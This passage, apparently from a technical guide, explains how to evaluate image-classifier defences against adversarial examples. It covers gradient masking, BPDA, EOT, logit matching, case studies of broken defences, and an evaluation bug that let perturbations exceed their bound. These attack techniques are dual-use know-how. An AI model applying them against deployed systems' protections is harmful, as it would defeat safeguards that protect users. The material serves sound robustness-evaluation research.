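| Silent success | the attack found an adversarial example but returned a later, correctly classified image | return the best image found |
| Incomplete optimisation | the last 10 steps account for at least 1% of the total improvement in the loss | use more or larger steps |
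| Transfer failure | the attack fools a substitute model but not the full defence | include the whole defence in the attack |
| Unconstrained attack failure | the attack fails even without a bound | change the loss |

The evaluator checks the first two indicators on a few images before running the full attack, because either fault would make that run useless. The evaluator checks the next three after the run. If none of them applies but the attack still fails, the evaluator removes the bound and checks the last one.

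Pintor and colleagues tested this procedure on seven defences, with 100 images each. The table gives each defence's accuracy under the original attack, under Auto-PGD with two losses, and under the original attack after the fixes.

| Defence | Original | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, DLR | After fixes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive distillation | 95% | 99% | 0% | 1% |
| k-Winners-Take-All | 67% | 35% | 28% | 9% |
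| Random input transformations | 32% | 12% | 12% | 0% |
| Ensemble trained for diversity | 48% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Detector from a combined defence | 77% | 3% | 68% | 1% |
| JPEG compression (transferred attacks before fixes) | 74% | 51% | 70% | 1% |
| Deep neural rejection, another detector | 75% | 2% | 20% | 3% |

On k-Winners-Take-All, the original PGD had found adversarial examples for 23% of the images and then discarded them. Two indicators still gave warnings after the fixes. The warnings were justified, because a stronger attack by Tramèr and colleagues reduced a similar network's accuracy to zero. On deep neural rejection, the DLR loss failed because the model's scores were nearly equal, which made the loss's denominator extremely small.

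None of the indicators gave a warning for an undefended network with 0% accuracy under attack or an adversarially trained one with 48%. But when Pintor and colleagues ran Auto-PGD on six more published defences, the unconstrained attack failed on at least two of ten images for every model. They concluded that all six evaluations were unreliable.

The published figures may still be close to correct. *Imbalanced Gradients* reports that one of the six models, which was adversarially trained with additional unlabelled images, had 59.56% accuracy under AutoAttack and 59.53% under the paper's own combination of attacks. A warning shows that an attack can fail where success is possible, but not how much a better attack would lower accuracy at 8/255.

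### Masking in TRADES

Adversarial training usually leaves useful gradients, but Li, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES*, found an exception. TRADES is a form of adversarial training from 2019 on which many later methods build. It minimises

CE(f(x), y) + β · max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of KL(f(x), f(x + δ))

The first term is the usual cross-entropy on the clean image. The second term uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL) to measure how far a perturbation can shift the predicted probabilities. β sets the weight of the second term.

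Li and colleagues trained an 18-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100 ten times, changing only the random seed. With β = 3, a batch size of 256 and a learning rate of 0.1, seven of the ten models masked their gradients. The researchers counted a model as masked if its accuracy was at least eight points higher under ten-step PGD than under Square Attack. Two models trained with these settings had the following accuracies:

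| Model | Clean | PGD, 10 steps | Square Attack | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | 53.6% | 24.4% | 24.3% | 20.3% |
| Masked | 55.9% | 28.7% | 12.2% | 10.4% |

The masked model is more accurate than the other model under PGD, but only half as accurate under AutoAttack. A researcher who uses PGD to select the best model may therefore choose a masked one.

The finding doesn't discredit TRADES models in general, because masking depended heavily on the training settings. At a batch size of 256, gradient masking occurred in all ten runs with β = 1 and in none with β = 6. Smaller batches and higher learning rates made it more likely. It was rare on CIFAR-10, where it occurred in one of six runs at β = 1 and in none at higher values. These experiments kept the learning rate constant. When Li and colleagues lowered it during training, as is common, three CIFAR-100 runs at β = 3 showed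 no masking, but three at β = 1 still did, averaging 28.8% accuracy under PGD and 4.8% under AutoAttack.

Li and colleagues detected the problem during training with a stationarity measure, the first-order stationary condition (FOSC). For an attack that has reached the image xₖ, it is

FOSC(xₖ) = max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of ⟨x + δ − xₖ, ∇ₓ L(xₖ, y)⟩

The angle brackets mean multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results. FOSC estimates how much further the loss could rise within the bound if it kept its current slope. Suppose the gradient for one pixel value is 2 and ε is 8/255. If the attack has already raised that pixel value to its limit, the pixel value adds nothing to FOSC. If the attack has lowered it to the opposite limit, it adds 2 × 16/255, or about 0.13. A FOSC near zero means the attack has converged, and a large FOSC means it stopped where the gradient still pointed to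 a higher loss.

In one run, FOSC rose sharply at epoch 102, while accuracy under PGD barely changed. Whenever FOSC jumped like this, Li and colleagues added random noise to the training images in the first ten batches of the next epoch. This raised the average accuracy of previously masked models under AutoAttack from 12.9% to 20.0%, about the same as for regular models.

FOSC is also zero when the gradient is zero, so an attack on a network with saturated logits would look perfectly converged even if it had failed. Talluri built the measure into an automated screening tool and reports that 92% of the configurations the tool flagged did mask their gradients. That figure does not show how many models with masked gradients the tool missed.

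### What PGD's path reveals

FOSC examines the point where an attack ends. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (Durgule, August 2026) tests whether the whole path can show how robust a model is. Durgule used three methods to train a small convolutional network on Fashion-MNIST, a set of greyscale clothing pictures, then recorded 20 steps of PGD on 3,000 correctly classified images per model.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy at ε = 0.1 | Accuracy at ε = 0.2 |
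|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images only | 91.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Adversarial, ε = 0.1 | 86.0% | 73.0% | 8.4% |
| Adversarial, ε = 0.2 | 84.4% | 75.3% | 68.2% |

The average loss followed similar curves for the two adversarially trained models and ended only 0.05 apart. Durgule concluded that the loss curve does not reliably indicate robustness, because the models' accuracies at ε = 0.2 differ by 60 points. But he had recorded the curves at ε = 0.1, where the two models are almost equally robust, so one would expect similar curves.

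His result for gradient direction is more informative. He measured how closely the directions of successive gradients matched, on a scale where 1 means identical. At the first step, the average was 0.76 for the model trained at 0.1 and 0.20 for the one trained at 0.2. The second model, whose gradients were less stable, was slightly more robust at the smaller bound and far more robust at the larger one. Stable gradients are therefore not a sign of a robust model, though they may make attacks easier.

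Durgule found that the number of steps before the first error separated the models best. This measure is close to robust accuracy, because the attack failed on the images that are still classified correctly after all 20 steps. The experiment also covers only one small network and one dataset.

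## Building an attack for a particular defence

When the standard attacks fail their checks, or can't handle a defence at all, the evaluator has to design a new attack. Papers that break defences usually present only the attack that worked, so readers don't learn how the attackers found it. Tramèr and colleagues therefore wrote up the whole process for their thirteen defences, including ideas that failed. They chose defences from three leading conferences (ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS), each to illustrate a different idea, and reported every one they had selected. Their procedure is roughly as follows:

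1. Read the paper and look for reasons why its attacks might have failed even though adversarial examples exist.
2. Read the code, which may differ from the description.
3. Turn these suspicions into hypotheses and test them with small experiments.
4. Write down the simplest loss that is high when the attack succeeds.
5. Choose a method to maximise it and run the attack.
6. If the attack fails, find out why, change the loss or the method, and try again.

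A defence's published results can contain clues about how to attack it. The ensemble whose training rewarded disagreement between its networks had a reported accuracy of 30.4% at ε = 0.02, higher than the 27.8% of a leading adversarially trained model. PGD from a random starting point also did worse than the same attack from the original image. Tramèr and colleagues suspected that the attacks had stopped too early, and confirmed this with longer runs.

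In another case, "Turning a Weakness into a Strength", a paper on a detector, reported that PGD succeeded 8.5% of the time with cross-entropy and over 32% with the logit difference. The two losses usually give results within a few percentage points of each other, and the gap led to the discovery that the code omitted the sign function from PGD. The length of each step therefore depended on the size of the gradient. For a confident network, the cross-entropy gradient can be 10⁻⁵ or smaller, so the attack barely changed the input. The designers said they had left the sign function out on purpose.

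Tramèr and colleagues start as close to plain PGD as possible, because it is easier to see why a simple attack fails. EMPIR, for example, takes a majority vote among three networks that store their numbers at different precisions. The attackers ran PGD on the average of the three networks' probabilities, although they knew that this only approximates a majority vote. After 100 steps, accuracy was 1.5% at ε = 0.031, so they did not need a more exact loss. The original evaluation had reported 13.5% at ε = 0.1, where the attacker has far more freedom.

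### Six recurring themes

Most of the thirteen attacks combine a few ideas. The most basic is to attack the whole defence. The "robust sparse Fourier transform" compresses each image, reconstructs it and passes the result to a classifier. The original evaluation used adversarial examples computed for the classifier alone, which compression made harmless. Every step of the compression is differentiable, so Tramèr and colleagues rewrote the code to allow backpropagation and attacked the compression and classifier together. The median attack changed 14.8 pixels, compared with about 15 for an undefended network.

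A complicated defence often depends on one or two parts, and an attack on those parts can be simpler and stronger. One defence trained many networks to answer yes-or-no questions about the image and chose the class whose code best matched the answers. The networks were ordinary, but the defence squeezed each answer into the range 0 to 1, took a logarithm, applied a softmax and took another logarithm for the loss, which made the gradients numerically unstable. Tramèr and colleagues removed the unstable steps and used a loss based on logit differences, which reduced accuracy from a claimed 57% to below 20% at ε = 0.031. Targeting each of the nine wrong classes from five starting points, and keeping any adversarial example found along the way, reduced it to below 5%. The original paper also reported nearly 40% accuracy at ε = 0.5, which is impossible unless the attack is failing.

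Sometimes the attacker needs a different objective. The Max-Mahalanobis defence trains a network g to place each image's features near a fixed point μ for its class, and predicts the class whose point is nearest. If one treats the negative distances as logits, the largest is near 0 and the others are near −200, much as in defensive distillation. Dividing them by a constant only reduced accuracy from 24% to 18%. The attackers then ignored the logits and moved the features straight towards the point of each wrong class t in turn, by minimising

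‖g(x′) − μₜ‖²

Accuracy fell below 0.5% at ε = 0.031.

An attack can also fail because improving its loss does not bring it closer to success. "Asymmetrical adversarial training" combines a classifier with one detector per class, and rejects an image if the detector for the predicted class gives it a low score. The designers' own attack first fooled the classifier and then raised the score of whichever wrong-class detector scored highest. If the classifier predicted "dog" but the truck detector scored highest, the attack would raise the truck detector's score while the dog detector still rejected the image. Tramèr and colleagues instead picked a target class, fooled the classifier into predicting it, and raised the score of that class's detector. They repeated this for all nine wrong classes. With thresholds that reject 5% of clean images, accuracy fell from 30% to 11%.

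The same mistake is still possible with AutoAttack. In *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)*, Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026) examined a defence that gives every class a "dummy" partner and counts a prediction of either one as the original class. If an attacked image of a cat has logits of 2 for "cat", 5 for "dummy cat" and 1 for "dog", a loss that only compares "cat" with the highest other logit treats the attack as successful, but the system still answers "cat". Accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 was 58.61% under AutoAttack and 29.52% under an attack that pushes down both the true class and its dummy.

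Even with a suitable loss, an attack can fail because of its search method. The original evaluation of the disagreeing ensemble listed many attacks, but several were similar to PGD and tended to fail on the same images. Tramèr and colleagues needed the boundary-following attack described earlier to fool the ensemble on the last 7% of images. When gradients are unreliable, an attack that uses only the model's outputs may do better.

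The last theme is defences that include adversarial training. ME-Net deletes random pixels and reconstructs the image before classifying it. In the original evaluation, a version trained on adversarial examples from an attack that ignored this randomness kept about 50% accuracy against a similar attack. An attack that averaged over the random deletions reduced accuracy to 32%. The same kind of network reaches over 40% with adversarial training alone, so the deletion and reconstruction probably weakened the training examples, as thermometer encoding did.

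### BPDA step by step

Suppose a defence applies a processing step g before the classifier f, and g has no useful derivative. BPDA needs a smooth function h that gives roughly the same output as g. Each step of the attack then works as follows:

1. Run the image through the real defence and record u = g(x).
2. Backpropagate from the loss to u.
3. Continue back to the image as if h had produced u.
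4. Take a PGD step with the result.

In symbols, the attacker uses

∇ₓ L ≈ h′(x)ᵀ · ∇ᵤ L(f(u), y), evaluated at u = g(x)

where h′(x) contains the derivative of each output of h with respect to each input. Many defences only clean the image slightly, so g(x) is close to x and h can be the identity function, h(x) = x. Step 3 then changes nothing, and the attacker simply applies the gradient at the cleaned image to the original one. Athalye and colleagues did this for JPEG compression and for a defence that rounds colour values.

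Suppose g rounds each pixel value to the nearest tenth. A value of 0.43 becomes 0.4, and the true derivative is zero. BPDA computes the gradient at 0.4, which may indicate that a higher value would raise the loss. Steps of 0.01 then move the pixel from 0.43 to 0.44, 0.45 and 0.46, which rounds to 0.5. The attacker has changed the pixel by 0.03, just within 8/255, and the classifier's input has changed by 0.1.

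The attacker must use the real g in step 1, because otherwise the loss is computed for a different model from the one being attacked. When Athalye and colleagues replaced g there too, the attack on PixelDefend stopped working, and the one on thermometer encoding became many times less effective. BPDA may also need more steps than ordinary PGD, since each gradient is slightly wrong.

BPDA is most likely to fail when no smooth function resembles the operation it replaces. "Turning a Weakness into a Strength" rejects an image if noise changes the prediction too much, or if an attack needs too many steps to change it. The designers' attack summed four loss terms and used BPDA for two of them. Tramèr and colleagues regard BPDA as a last resort, suitable only for functions that are already almost differentiable.

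Their own attack on this detector needed no derivative of its tests. They made a high-confidence adversarial example x′ and searched the line between it and the original image x:

x_α = α · x′ + (1 − α) · x

The search moved the point closer to the decision boundary if it withstood noise but was too far away, and moved it back if noise affected it too much. By halving the interval each time, it soon found a point that passed both tests, sometimes at an α below 0.0001. Accuracy fell to 0% on CIFAR-10 and below 1% on ImageNet, and the detector rejected none of the attacks.

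### EOT step by step

Expectation over transformation comes from work on physical objects. In *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (2017), Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues set out to 3D-print a turtle that a classifier would label a rifle from any angle. They optimised its surface pattern over random viewpoints, lighting and camera noise. The classifier labelled 82 of 100 photographs "rifle" and two "turtle".

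Against a randomised defence, the random choice r happens inside the model instead of in front of the camera. The attacker wants a perturbation that works on average over r, and can estimate the gradient of that average from n draws:

∇ₓ E[L(fᵣ(x), y)] = E[∇ₓ L(fᵣ(x), y)] ≈ (1/n) · Σᵢ ∇ₓ L(f_rᵢ(x), y)

E is the average over r. At every PGD step, the attacker draws n new samples of r and moves in the direction of the averaged gradient.

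Averaging the gradient over n random draws reduces its random error by a factor of the square root of n. With 40 draws, the error is about 6.3 times smaller, but each step takes 40 times as much computation. On ME-Net without adversarial training, a PGD attack using BPDA left 35% accuracy. Averaging over 40 deletion patterns reduced the accuracy to 15%.

When a defence randomises its input, the attack has to average gradients over that randomness at every step. "Mixup inference" blends the input with random other images and averages the logits over the blends. Its designers ran several attacks and averaged the finished perturbations, but each attack had already followed poor gradients. Tramèr and colleagues backpropagated through all the blends at every step, which reduced accuracy from about 57% to 43.9%. The network's accuracy without the blending was 42.5%, so the defence added only 1.4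 percentage points.

Averaging over more draws removes random variation from a gradient estimate, but it doesn't help if the estimate is wrong in the same way every time. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026) makes this point about its own defence, which deliberately misleads attackers who estimate gradients from the model's scores.

A high average loss can also come from a few very wrong answers. For example, a defence for a two-class problem might pick one of two networks at random for each prediction. A perturbation that gives the networks losses of 5 and 0.1 averages 2.55 but fools only the first network, while one that gives both a loss of 1 has a lower average but fools both. *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (2022) reports that an attack called ARC finds adversarial examples for such ensembles much more effectively than PGD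 with EOT. According to *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations* (2023), ARC works through the networks one at a time and estimates the direction to each one's decision boundary. Since an ensemble has only a few networks, the attacker can compute the average loss exactly, so EOT's weakness here cannot come from averaging over too few random draws.

### "The Odds are Odd"

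The noise-based detector mentioned earlier shows how an evaluation can use EOT and still miss the problem. Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019), in *The Odds are Odd*, started from the observation that noise affects adversarial examples differently from ordinary images. Suppose the classifier predicts class y. Its lead over another class i is

mᵢ(x) = z_y(x) − zᵢ(x)

where z are the logits. The detector adds many random noise patterns η to the image and measures how much of the lead disappears on average:

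Dᵢ(x) = mᵢ(x) − E[mᵢ(x + η)]

The detector then standardises Dᵢ, using its mean and spread over clean images with the same pair of classes, and rejects the image if the result exceeds a threshold for any class i. The designers set the thresholds so that the detector rejects only a small share of clean images, such as 1%.

The invented numbers below show why common attacks are conspicuous. They leave out the standardisation and assume a threshold of 3.

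| Image | Lead | Average lead with noise | D | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary image | 8 | 7 | 1 | no |
| PGD | 30 | 12 | 18 | yes |
| Minimum-norm attack | 0.1 | −4 | 4.1 | yes |
| PGD with EOT | 30 | 24 | 6 | yes |
| Logits copied from an ordinary image | 8 | 6 | 2 | no |

PGD gives the wrong class an abnormally large lead, and noise removes much of it. A minimum-norm attack instead stops just past the decision boundary, where the lead is so small that a little noise is enough to push the image back into its original class.

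On a large ResNet for CIFAR-10, Roth and colleagues detected 99.1% of PGD attacks at 8/255 while rejecting 0.2% of clean images. They then designed an attack for their own defence, using PGD on the loss averaged over 100 noisy copies of the image. Detection fell to 71.4%, with 4.5% of clean images rejected. They also tried backpropagating through the statistical test, but found the averaging attack more effective.

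EOT makes the wrong class's lead more resistant to noise, but the loss still rewards an enormous lead, and even a small fraction of an enormous lead can exceed the threshold. A successful attack has to look ordinary in both respects. Tramèr and colleagues therefore picked a clean image xₜ from another class and used PGD to minimise

‖z(x′) − z(xₜ)‖²

If the logits match, the classifier gives the attacked image the other image's label by an ordinary margin. This attack cut the detection rate to 17%, or to 10% for a version of the defence that uses ten kinds of noise. Because each kind of noise can cause a false alarm, that version needs looser thresholds to keep the same overall false alarm rate.

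The matching loss doesn't account for noise, so some images still lost too much of their lead under noise. Adding EOT to the loss cut the detection rate to 0%, below the rate for clean images.

Hosseini, Kannan and Poovendran (2019), in *Are Odds Really Odd?*, independently broke the detector in a similar way. Their attack matched the average logits of a whole class, with and without noise, instead of those of a single image. They compared attacks on a 56-layer ResNet at four noise levels. With 5% of clean images rejected, the detector caught between 49% and 88% of the attacks that only averaged over noise (EOT), and at most 2.2% of the matching attacks. With only 1% of clean images rejected, averaging alone brought detection down to 3.6% at one noise level. So without the change of objective, EOT sometimes worked almost as well, but not reliably.

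Hosseini and colleagues then trained a new detector on the matching attacks, and it caught 62.7% of them. When they added this detector's output to the attack's loss, it caught only 1.7%. After 25 rounds of attacking and retraining, the detector caught 83.1% of the original matching attacks but only 2.9% of attacks designed for it. Hosseini and colleagues concluded that logits can't be used to detect adversarial examples, but experiments on one undefended network aren't enough to support such a general claim. Tramèr and colleagues expect logit matching to fail against an adversarially trained classifier, because small perturbations can't easily give an image the logits of another class.

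### Thirteen defences

Tramèr and colleagues weakened all thirteen defences and reduced most of them to about the level of the same model without the defence. The table gives some of the CIFAR-10 results under ℓ∞ bounds. The claimed figures for ME-Net come from Tramèr and colleagues' reproductions, which agreed with the ME-Net paper.

| Defence | Bound | Claimed accuracy | Final accuracy | Main change to the attack |
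|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error-correcting codes | 0.031 | 57% | under 5% | removed unstable steps |
| Ensemble trained for diversity | 0.01 | 48% | 0% | more steps, second type of attack |
| Mixup inference | 8/255 | 57% | 43.9% | backpropagated through the blends |
| ME-Net | 8/255 | 35% | 15% | added EOT |
| ME-Net with adversarial training | 8/255 | 50% | 32% | added EOT |
| Asymmetrical training, classifier and detectors | 8/255 | 30% | 11% | one target class at a time |
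| Asymmetrical training, detectors only | 8/255 | 55% | 37% | one target class at a time |

The model in the last row has no separate classifier and predicts the class whose detector scores highest. The designers' attack used a loss that raised the highest score among the wrong classes. An attack can do this without changing the prediction, by raising every class's score equally.

Several defences therefore kept some robustness. Most of what remains in the Mixup row comes from the adversarially trained network the defence was added to. The plain version of ME-Net kept some robustness without adversarial training, and Tramèr and colleagues think this may be because training on incomplete images makes a network slightly more robust.

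They also write that nearly all thirteen papers had tested adaptive attacks, but their accounts of the individual defences suggest that fewer did. The papers on the Fourier transform, the Max-Mahalanobis loss and error-correcting codes had no adaptive evaluation, and EMPIR's had no explicit one, although its code included gradients similar to BPDA. A common fault in the other papers was reusing an attack that had broken an earlier defence without fitting it to the new one. None of the final attacks required a new technique.

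The designers of twelve of the defences replied and confirmed the results. Tramèr and colleagues chose the thirteen defences to illustrate different ideas, so the fact that all thirteen failed cannot be used to estimate how many published defences would fail. It does show that peer review at leading conferences, even combined with an attempt at an adaptive attack, did not catch these mistakes.

### When to stop

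Failed attacks never prove that a defence is robust, so the search for a successful one has no natural end. Tramèr and colleagues add that for any given attack, someone can build a defence that stops it without being robust. An evaluator therefore can't rely on a fixed list. Tramèr and colleagues also doubt that software can take over designing attacks.

The evaluation of asymmetrical training shows how researchers can justify stopping an attack while the model's accuracy is still above 0%. The defence was simple and showed no sign of gradient masking. Changing an image to maximise a detector's score produced a recognisable picture of that class, as happens with other robust models. The attack was also simple, which made errors in it less likely. Doubling the PGD steps to 200 and using ten random starts lowered accuracy by only one more point. A better attack may still exist, but other researchers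 can check each of these reasons.

For ME-Net, the failed attempts are part of the evidence:

| Attack on ME-Net without adversarial training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| PGD with BPDA for the whole processing step | 35% |
| The same, averaged over 40 deletion patterns | 15% |
| The same, but with BPDA only for the reconstruction | slightly above 15% |
| PGD on the classifier alone, without the processing | not below 10% |

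The third attempt tested whether BPDA was too crude. The reconstructed images did not closely resemble the originals, which broke the assumption behind the identity function, but a more exact version of BPDA didn't help. The last attempt suggested that little room for improvement remained, because even the bare classifier kept 10% accuracy.

Attackers also stop many searches because they require too much computation. A second version of ME-Net uses a slower reconstruction method, which takes about a second per image. The attackers ran only their best existing attack on it, which left 13% accuracy, and didn't design one for that version. They also stopped early on Mixup inference because of the computation required, and said that more steps or restarts would probably lower its accuracy further. A real attacker may have more time. Athalye and colleagues argue that a threat model should not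 artificially limit computation, since a defence that only slows attacks down is no more robust.

An evaluator should report which hypotheses they tested, what each attempt achieved, and how many steps, restarts and random draws they used. This matters most when the designers of a defence evaluate it themselves, because they have less reason than an outsider to keep looking after an attack has failed. *ATAC* (2025), which proposes a defence that corrects images before classification, describes two adaptive attacks with access to every component, including the threshold that triggers the correction. One tries to trigger the correction while using expectation over transformation (EOT) to maximise the loss of the whole system. From these details, an outsider can see which ideas the designers have tried and start with a different one.

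## One evaluation from start to finish

This section follows the multi-resolution self-ensemble, mentioned above, from the original claim to the final figure. *Ensemble everything everywhere* (Fort and Lakshminarayanan, August 2024) proposed it as a way to make a classifier robust without adversarial training. Fort wrote in a blog post, *Solving adversarial attacks in computer vision as a baby version of general AI alignment*, that it matched or beat the best known robustness with 100 to 1,000 times less computation.

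### Noisy copies and voting layers

The defence makes four copies of a CIFAR image, at 32, 16, 8 and 4 pixels a side, and enlarges them all to the same size. It adds random noise to each copy, shifts it by up to three pixels, and slightly changes its contrast and colour. The network, usually a 152-layer ResNet already trained on ImageNet, receives the copies as one stack with twelve colour channels instead of three. The paper gives the strength of the noise as 0.1 in one place and 0.2 in another, both much larger than the attack's 8/255 (about 0.03). The idea comes from the human eye, which makes constant small movements and sees less detail away from the centre of its view.

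The defence also uses predictions from many of the intermediate layers, each of which has its own small linear classifier trained to predict the class from that layer's output. When Fort and Lakshminarayanan attacked the final prediction at 8/255, the classifiers on most of the earlier layers still gave the right class. An attack on a middle layer mainly fooled the classifiers on nearby layers. The designers therefore combined the layers' predictions by vote and called the result a self-ensemble.

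These experiments attacked one layer at a time, so they provide little evidence about an attack designed to fool all the layers together. An attacker would use that kind of attack when the layers' predictions are combined by vote.

### CrossMax on a small table

If the votes were simply averaged, one layer with a huge logit for the wrong class could outweigh all the others. CrossMax, the rule that combines the votes, prevents this in three steps:

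1. In each layer, subtract the layer's highest logit from all its logits.
2. For each class, subtract the highest value that any layer now gives it.
3. Score each class by its k-th highest value across the layers, and predict the class with the highest score.

For a self-ensemble, k is 3. The designers borrowed the idea from Vickrey auctions, in which the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid, so an extravagant winning bid doesn't affect the price.

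In this invented example, the image shows a cat and an attack has fooled layer D. Each cell lists the values for cat, dog and ship.

| Layer | Logits | After step 1 | After step 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6, 3, 2 | 0, −3, −4 | 0, −3, 0 |
| B | 5, 4, −2 | 0, −1, −7 | 0, −1, −3 |
| C | 7, 5, −2 | 0, −2, −9 | 0, −2, −5 |
| D | 2, 20, 1 | −18, 0, −19 | −18, 0, −15 |
| Combined | average: 5, 8, −0.25 | | third highest: 0, −2, −5 |

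The average gives "dog" because of layer D alone, while CrossMax gives "cat". Raising layer D's dog logit from 20 to 2,000 would not change the CrossMax scores.

The same arithmetic gives PGD poor gradients. Wherever "cat" is a layer's top class, step 1 sets its logit to 0, and a small change to the image leaves it there. The cat score therefore has no gradient as long as three layers rank "cat" first. The dog score of −2 comes from layer C, so its gradient only shows how to fool layer C. Once the attack raises layer C's dog value by more than one point, layer B supplies the third-highest value and the gradient changes direction. This switching can stop an attack from finding adversarial examples that exist, as changes in the winning activations did in k-Winners-Take-All. Fort and Lakshminarayanan saw the switching as an advantage because it forces the attacker to keep changing targets.

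### Why the claim looked credible

The best version combined three self-ensembles. On CIFAR-10, it correctly classified 90.2% of clean images and about 72% of images perturbed by up to 8/255 using the version of AutoAttack meant for randomised models. The top model on the RobustBench leaderboard, which used adversarial training, scored 73.71%. On CIFAR-100, the defence scored 48%, above the leaderboard's best of 42.67%. It had also been tested with the right version of AutoAttack, while many broken defences had never been tested with AutoAttack at all. Fort and Lakshminarayanan presented the work at a NeurIPS workshop on adversarial machine learning.

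The designers had also checked for gradient masking. In one CIFAR-100 model, they replaced step 3 of CrossMax with a plain average, and accuracy under attack fell from 57.8% to 39.1%. They reasoned that accidental masking would have caused a much larger drop. But both versions added random noise to the image, so the comparison could not detect masking caused by the noise.

The most persuasive evidence was that attacks on this network produced pictures, rather than the static-like patterns seen in attacks on an ordinary network. Taking 400 gradient steps from a plain grey square towards a class created a recognisable example of that class. An attack that turned a pear into an apple added an edge that divided the fruit into two apples, and one that turned a cloud into a mountain reused the white of the cloud as snow. Fort and Lakshminarayanan proposed the Interpretability-Robustness Hypothesis,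 which is that a model will be robust if attacks on it usually look meaningful to people.

Such pictures are weak evidence of robustness to perturbations of up to 8/255. The pear and the cloud came from attacks that could change each pixel value by up to 128/255, sixteen times the bound. Even if following the gradient that far produces a recognizable apple, a small, meaningless pattern could still make the network misclassify the image. Robust accuracy depends on the worst perturbation within the bound, and the pictures show only the perturbations that one search found.

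The paper also contains a result that undermines the hypothesis. Fort and Lakshminarayanan attacked seven pretrained ImageNet classifiers with a perturbation built from patterns at every resolution from 1 × 1 to 224 × 224, adding noise and small shifts during the search. This produced recognisable pictures, and GPT-4 and Gemini Advanced correctly named the content in all eight cases they tried. The pictures were meaningful because of the way the attack built its perturbation. The defence puts several resolutions, noise and shifts inside the network, so the network's gradients could look meaningful even if it were not robust. Recognisable pictures had also counted in favour of asymmetrical adversarial training, but there they supported the results of a simple attack that had stopped improving.

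### Warning signs

One warning sign was in the paper's own results, which list the headline accuracy and the accuracy after each of the two attacks in AutoAttack's randomised version.

| Model | Clean | Headline | After APGD, cross-entropy | After APGD, DLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, one self-ensemble | 87.1% | 53.1% | 50.0% | 43.8% |
| CIFAR-10, three combined | 90.2% | 71.9% | 68.8% | 68.8% |
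| CIFAR-100, one self-ensemble | 65.7% | 46.3% | 34.8% | 30.1% |
| CIFAR-100, three combined | 67.7% | 48.2% | 40.6% | 37.3% |

If an image counts as robust only when it survives every attack, the headline figure cannot be higher than the others. It was probably higher because the designers fed the attacked images back through the network, which classified some of them correctly the second time because of new random noise. Which figure is right depends on how many tries the attacker gets, but at 37.3% the CIFAR-100 model would no longer beat the leaderboard's 42.67%.

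The designers also wrote that they ran the randomised attacks only at the end, "without any tuning against them for fairness". This allows a fair comparison with other models on a leaderboard, but it also means that nobody had yet adapted an attack to the defence.

In November 2024, Zhang, Nikolić and colleagues reported in *Gradient Masking All-at-Once* that the randomness and the voting rule both masked the gradients. Two signs of this were the spiky loss surface and the original evaluation's result on the binarization test, which it passed on only 60% of images.

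### The attack, stage by stage

Zhang and colleagues then improved the attack in stages. These are the results of their corrected evaluation on CIFAR-10 at ℓ∞ 8/255:

| Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| AutoAttack | 61.8% |
| PGD with many steps | 54.0% |
| Transfer from a model without CrossMax | 32.6% |
| EOT added | 27.5% |
| Further tuning | 11.3% |
| Best of two attacks on each image | 10.9% |

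The first change was a longer search. It lowered the defence's accuracy under attack by almost eight points, which suggested that AutoAttack had stopped too early or searched in the wrong direction.

The largest single drop came from computing the perturbations on a model without CrossMax and then testing them on the full defence. This transfer attack did far more damage than the earlier white-box attacks, which is a standard sign of masking. The voting rule had kept the white-box attacks from finding adversarial examples that already existed. The model without CrossMax worked so well as a surrogate because it was otherwise identical to the defence. Perturbations transferred from an unrelated network might have failed, and the evaluators might have taken that failure as evidence of robustness.

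Averaging gradients over random draws (EOT) lowered accuracy by another five points. The size of each drop depends on the order of the changes, so this one doesn't show that the noise mattered less than CrossMax. Tuning then lowered accuracy by another 16 points without adding any new idea about the defence. If Zhang and colleagues had stopped after EOT, their diagnosis would have been correct, but their accuracy estimate would have been more than twice their final one.

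In the last row, the evaluators kept the stronger of two attacks for each image. This gained only 0.4 points because the two attacks failed on almost the same images.

On CIFAR-100, accuracy fell from 48% under AutoAttack to 14%. The results for both datasets come from only 100 test images, with ten runs of the randomised defence, so the final CIFAR-10 accuracy has a margin of error of about six points either way. That margin is too wide for a precise ranking but too small to explain the 51-point drop on CIFAR-10. The defence ended far below the 44% that Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network from 2017 kept under AutoAttack.

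### The evaluators' own mistake

The first version of this evaluation reported accuracies near zero. Fort tried to reproduce the attack with his own code, which recorded the size of every perturbation, and got inconsistent results. He then read the evaluators' code and found the error shortly before the NeurIPS conference in December 2024.

The function that ran PGD was correct and kept its output within 8/255 of the image it received. But each new round of the attack gave it the previous round's output instead of the original image, so a pixel that started at 100 could reach 108 in the first round, 116 in the second and 124 in the third. One of the published attack's images differed from its original by 83/255, more than ten times the bound.

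Continuing a search from an earlier result is sensible, as long as the function receives both the image to start from and the original image, from which it measures the change.

Testing the PGD function on its own would not have revealed the error, because the function respected the bound. The usual checks would have missed it too, because they are designed to detect attacks that are too weak, and this one succeeded on nearly every image. The evaluators also had good reason to expect this result, since the defence did mask its gradients. But a perturbation of 83/255 is plainly visible, so looking at a few of the attacked images would have raised suspicion.

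Jie Zhang, the first author, agreed with Fort's assessment on 10 December, and Florian Tramèr, the senior author, publicly called the error "an unfortunate mistake" two days later. On 4 February 2025 they published the corrected evaluation under a new title. This time they checked the saved images with a separate script.

A checking script of this kind can be very short:

1. Load the test images and labels from the dataset, not from the attack's memory.
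2. Check that no saved pixel value differs from its original by more than ε or lies outside the range 0 to 1.
3. Classify the saved images with the unmodified defence, repeatedly if it is random.
4. Count the errors.

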